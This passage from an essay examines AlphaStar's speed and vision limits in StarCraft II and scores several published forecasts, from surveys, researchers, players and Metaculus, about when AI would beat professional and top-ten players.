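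In practice the agents slowed down a lot. In the replays Korzekwa examined, from accounts that players had identified as AlphaStar, the highest peak was 380 APM, outside combat. Vinyals and colleagues report averages of 200 to 259 APM for the final agents, depending on race, and 234 to 317 for their opponents. The fastest 0.1% of the agents' readings started at between 537 and 823 APM, so bursts still happened, but the human figures were 789 to 1,663. Held-down keys probably explain much of those human extremes.

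AlphaStar's reactions were also slower on average. It took about 110 milliseconds to process an observation and act, and it had to wait between observations. It could respond in little more than 110 milliseconds to something that happened just before an observation, but it took longer if the event came just after one.

AlphaStar still had some advantages over human players. It could select any set of its units anywhere on the map, where humans have to rely on groups they have already assigned to keys. It could aim more accurately than a human outside the camera view, though less accurately inside it. It could also directly read information that a human has to remember or work out, such as an enemy unit's armour upgrades and the time until its next shot. The researchers say the agents did not seem to exploit their advantages in selection and aim, because training had kept them close to human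 habits.

They rely on TLO for this, who found the control "excellent and precise" but not beyond what a human could theoretically do. TLO knows the game far better than most of the critics, but he also helped set the limits and was an author of the paper. But Scientific American reports that players who watched the replays saw actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a person.

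The researchers also varied the cap during training. A lower cap made agents weaker, as expected, but so did a higher one, possibly because the agents then worked more on fine control and less on varied strategies. These agents played only other agents, so the test can't show how much speed helps against a human. It does suggest that letting AlphaStar click faster did not reliably make it stronger.

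The complaint about speed is strong against the December matches and fairly weak against the ladder results. Limiting AlphaStar to a camera view resolves most of the complaint about vision, though not the part about pixels. The complaint about exploitable mistakes is harder to dismiss. Lowko, a Dutch streamer in the league below Grandmaster, beat an opponent who dropped workers into his base to fight and lifted buildings off the ground when the game was already lost. After watching the replay, he concluded that the opponent was AlphaStar. Korzekwa writes that others saw it wall itself into its own base, crowd its army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one enemy unit, and persist with a failing plan.

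Some of those games may have involved the weaker, half-trained agents that DeepMind also tested that summer. But in October MaNa said he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses". Dave Churchill, who researches StarCraft programs at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was the strongest StarCraft AI so far but remained vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before.

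## What people forecast, and how each forecast came out

AlphaStar first beat a professional 25 months after the BlizzCon announcement of 4 November 2016, and the Nature paper on its ladder games came out just under three years after the announcement. Several forecasters said "a professional" or "the best players" without making clear how strong an opponent they meant, so whether their forecasts were right can depend on how those words are read.

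The earliest careful forecast comes from Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, who surveyed machine-learning researchers months before the announcement. In January 2017 Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, put a probability on his own guess, and later that year MIT Technology Review interviewed two star players and a bot researcher. After AlphaStar's first wins, Korzekwa polled friends and colleagues about what they expected next. Irpan (2019), in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, went back over forecasts he had made that year. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a user called SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050 (2019) asked *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?*

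| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, May–June 2016 | Even odds by 2022 that a lab could build a program that beats the best players half the time from video | Nobody had shown it publicly by February 2023 |
| Brundage, January 2017 | "Professional StarCraft player beaten by AI system" by the end of 2018: 50% | Happened on 12 December 2018 |
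| Byun Hyun Woo, 2017 | AI won't beat a professional, "at least not in my lifetime" | Wrong within two years |
| Dave Churchill, 2017 | AI trounces a professional like Byun or Lee within five to ten years | Much too late for a professional, still open for a champion |
| Lee Jaedong, 2017 | AI could defeat a professional (no date) | Right |
| A forum poster, December 2017 | AI beats top players within 2018 | Right if MaNa counts as a top player |
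| Another poster, December 2017 | No breakthrough in the next year | Wrong by days |
| Irpan, February 2019 | Even with speed limits, AlphaStar can beat "any pro" within a year: over 50% | Did not happen |
| Irpan, July 2019 | AlphaStar will "beat everyone in blind games" on the ladder | Wrong: it won 61 of its last 90 |
| Korzekwa's respondents, early 2019 | A program clearly better than the best humans, from pixels and at human speed: median two years | Did not happen in time |
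| Metaculus users, from November 2019 | Date on which an AI defeats a top-ten player | Not by 30 November 2023 |

### The 2016 survey

Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 researchers replied. Each saw only a few of the survey's 32 tasks, and 24 people answered the one on StarCraft II. That task required a program to beat the best human players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen". AlphaStar did not meet that condition because it did not play from video of the screen.

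Survey respondents forecast when the task would be "feasible", not when a lab would do it. Grace (2020) explains in *Atari early* that "feasible" means one of the best-resourced labs could do the task in less than a year if it chose to. A task can therefore become feasible without anyone attempting it.

Grace and colleagues report a median of six years, or mid-2022, while Korzekwa gives 2021 from the same survey. The figures differ because the researchers asked the question in two ways. Some respondents gave the number of years until the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and their medians were two, five and ten years. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within ten years and within two longer periods, a form of the question that tends to produce later dates. For the six-year figure, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the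 curves from both groups, and found where the average reached 50%. If the 24 respondents split evenly, each form of the question had about a dozen answers, so a difference of one year means very little.

Reviewers have mostly agreed that AlphaStar did not fulfil the forecast, but for different reasons. In September 2019 Korzekwa left it unresolved because of the video condition, though he thought a program that played from video was within reach. Grace wrote in April 2020 that StarCraft seemed close but that nobody had met the task exactly as stated. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues did not count the task as achieved by January 2022 because AlphaStar had not beaten the very best players. They also wrote, incorrectly, that AlphaStar used video input.

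Zhang and colleagues ran their own survey in late 2019. They left StarCraft off the list of tasks for new respondents. They also asked when each task would be "achieved and made public" instead of when it would be feasible, because a public achievement is easier to check.

A researcher who scored the 2016 forecasts in February 2023 first marked the StarCraft task as met, because "the best players" could mean professionals and AlphaStar had won most of its games against them. After a reader objected that AlphaStar had never beaten the champions, the researcher changed this to not met.

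The change made no difference to how well the respondents scored. The researcher used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. The median respondent gave the task about a 50% chance of being achieved by the cutoff, which scores about 0.25 whether or not it was.

It is harder to judge whether the task was *feasible* by 2022 than whether anyone had done it. The wording sets no limit on speed, so a lab could have used an agent even faster than the one that beat MaNa 5–0. The lab would have had to add a component that turned the screen image into something like AlphaStar's list of units, which sounds manageable. It would also have had to fix the blunders that let MaNa win the live game, because a champion who played the agent repeatedly would look for them. Nobody has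 shown that a year would have been enough to fix them.

The lack of a public attempt is weak evidence either way, since DeepMind considered its StarCraft work complete in 2019. The 2016 respondents also expected AI to beat the best humans at the mobile game Angry Birds within about three years, and by 2022 it still hadn't. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this task may have been feasible but that no large lab had put effort into it. The StarCraft forecast may also have been about right but never tested.

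### Forecasts about beating a professional

MIT Technology Review asked Byun, the 24-year-old winner of the 2016 StarCraft II World Championship Series, and Lee, a recently retired professional, how they would do against a program like AlphaGo. Byun doubted that AI could beat a professional in his lifetime. He thought programs reacted badly to unexpected situations and would struggle to make both short-term and long-term decisions well. Lee thought a bot could win because it never tires and can act much faster than a person.

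Lee was closer than Byun on the result and on an important part of the reason for it, AlphaStar's speed in combat. Byun can't blame his wrong forecast on that advantage, because he opposed any limit on a bot's speed, saying it would defeat the point of the contest. Lee wanted a cap at a high human level.

Byun's view of how programs fail held up better than his forecast. He planned to use "irregular and unconventional playing tactics" and to stop the program from scouting his base. MaNa won the live game in January 2019 with a tactic that the agent repeatedly failed to handle.

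Churchill had run a yearly competition for StarCraft bots for six years, and he described the entrants as low amateurs that had never beaten a proficient human. Given that record, his guess of five to ten years was reasonable. He added that Go experts would have given the same answer a month before AlphaGo came out, and that "you never know". AlphaStar beat TLO and MaNa the following year. But the magazine had asked about a professional "like Byun or Lee", and Byun was a world champion. If the forecast is about players of that standard, its period runs from 2022 to 2027 and has not yet ended.

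Brundage's date was very close. In January 2017 he gave a 50% chance that AI would beat a professional by the end of 2018, and AlphaStar beat TLO 19 days before that deadline. MaNa, who unlike TLO was playing his usual race, also lost before the end of the year. Brundage thought deep reinforcement learning, more hardware and more researchers might be enough, though he also considered it plausible that the field needed longer-term breakthroughs. AlphaStar's training relied heavily on deep reinforcement learning and large amounts of hardware.

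Brundage (2018) reported in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* that he had since turned this forecast into a bet. DeepMind kept the wins secret until 24 January 2019, so anyone who settled the bet on New Year's Eve from public information would have got it wrong. Brundage also marked down a related forecast that one of the top three bots in the 2017 StarCraft competition would use deep learning. The best bot that did so came fourth. The public competitions gave little sign of how soon a large lab would beat a professional.

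Players disagreed just as much. On a StarCraft forum in May 2017, one poster thought that an AI with unlimited speed would be unbeatable within a year, but that one capped at 400 actions per minute would not beat a human for a long time. In mid-December, another poster noted that an OpenAI program had recently beaten professionals at one-on-one Dota 2, and predicted that AI would beat top StarCraft players by the end of 2018. A sceptic replied that DeepMind hardly mentioned StarCraft II on its website or in its recent papers, and expected no breakthrough in the next year. AlphaStar beat TLO just within that year. The sceptic's evidence was reasonable, but a company that announces results only when it is ready can be silent whether or not it is making progress.

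Others also expected progress to take longer. Packt Hub quoted someone who had bet, three years before the January 2019 announcement, that AI would still be unable to compete with professionals by 2021. That person conceded after the announcement. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher, told Scientific American that he had expected AlphaStar's ladder result to take a couple of years longer.

### What DeepMind expected in 2018

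Vinyals said in 2016 that DeepMind was a long way from challenging a professional. In March 2018 Groot asked him whether the program would ever be better than any human. He said of the very best players, "I cannot predict whether we will be able to beat them or not."

Vinyals gave another update at BlizzCon on 3 November 2018. According to Blizzard Entertainment's *Watch the DeepMind*, the agent could carry out basic strategies built around a strong economy and defend against tricks such as the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds gun turrets next to the opponent's base early in the game. Korzekwa notes that Vinyals also showed the agent learning to beat the hardest built-in computer opponent. When someone asked whether they could play against it that day, he said it was "still a bit early in the research".

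AlphaStar beat TLO 39 days later. Vinyals was probably not hiding a finished program, because the two-week league that produced the December agents had probably not started in early November, and he expected TLO to win. He led the project and had far better information than any outsider, but he did not foresee the result a few weeks ahead.

### A top-ten player, and everyone else

Neither of AlphaStar's opponents in December was among the world's ten best players. CDRinfo's *DeepMind AI Beats Professional StarCraft II Players* (2019) ranks TLO 44th in the world and MaNa 13th. MaNa may have ranked lower than that, because *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) places him 13th in the standings of a single tournament circuit. Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar reached a "broadly high professional level", which does not mean that it was generally stronger than MaNa.

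The Metaculus question on top-ten players opened on 17 November 2019, and 154 people made forecasts. It closed on 30 November 2023 without the event having happened, and the final community forecast was for a date after that. DeepMind had moved on, so those four years don't show how hard it would have been to go further, even though they are long compared with the 25 months it took to beat a professional.

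AlphaStar may have played informally against the champion Serral, one of the best players. Digital Trends (2019) reports that visitors to BlizzCon could play AlphaStar on arcade computers on 1 and 2 November 2019, but doesn't mention Serral. Before the convention, a poster in the forum thread *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races* (2019) claimed that Serral had beaten AlphaStar when it played Terran. A commenter in 2023 wrote instead that AlphaStar had won about two-thirds of its games against Serral, who was playing under heavy restrictions.

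These remarks are second-hand, may describe different games, and don't establish a score. If AlphaStar won any of the games, it literally defeated a top-ten player, but a casual game under restrictions is poor evidence of which side was stronger.

In February 2019, Irpan forecast a much harder feat. He expected that within a year AlphaStar would be able to beat any professional in a best-of-five series, with any pairing of races and on any maps. This assumed that DeepMind would make the agent use a camera but add no other restrictions. He still put the chance above 50% if DeepMind also limited the agent's speed. DeepMind did limit it, so only the second forecast applies. By November he had lowered his estimate from about 55% to 45%, and the year ended without such a result.

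Irpan's July forecast failed sooner. When Blizzard announced the ladder games, he expected AlphaStar to beat everyone, and he later called this "rather decidedly wrong". He explained that DeepMind usually announced things only when it was very confident of the result, so he had assumed AlphaStar was already good enough. He came to think that DeepMind had disclosed the test partly for legal reasons, because the program would play members of the public. DeepMind was confident that the test was worth running, but not necessarily that AlphaStar would win.

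The sceptic on the forum mistakenly took DeepMind's silence to mean slow progress, while Irpan wrongly took its announcement to mean success.

### The best player on human terms

Korzekwa's poll in January and February 2019 included the most strictly worded question. He asked when the public would see an agent that received only screen pixels, had human-level reaction speed and actions per minute, and was "very clearly better than the best humans". The 20 usable replies came from his Facebook friends, his colleagues at AI Impacts and members of an effective altruism group. Their median answer was two years. When he gave more weight to people with more expertise, the average was a little under four years, or roughly the end of 2022. Both forecasts were too early, since according to Metaculus no AI had beaten even a top-ten player by November 2023.

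The same people said that AlphaStar had not surprised them much. Eight had expected its level of play at about that time, seven had expected it later, one earlier, and four had had no expectation. They already knew the result when they answered, though, and people can easily misremember having expected something that has just happened. Korzekwa warned that he had not worded the forecasting questions carefully enough to support firm conclusions.

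People also disagree about whether a program should have to win within human limits. Korzekwa argues that everyone already knows computers are fast, so the interesting comparison is between the decisions that programs and people make. Some players went further and said they would be impressed only when an AI won at *less* than human speed. Irpan replied that StarCraft tests both choosing the right move and executing it, so a program that wins with mediocre moves and excellent execution has found a strategy that the game allows. He sees this more as a feature of the game than as a fault in AlphaStar.

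Irpan is right about what counts as winning at StarCraft. But many people had followed the project to see whether a machine could plan and adapt better than a champion, and a win that came from acting faster would not have shown that. The ladder agents came closer to a fair test, since their average speed was well below the 400 APM that the forum poster had named in May 2017, although their fastest bursts exceeded it. According to Irpan, they won some games against professionals and lost others. The poster had expected a win to take a "long time". Beating a professional took a little over two years, and no agent had beaten a top-ten player when the Metaculus question closed.
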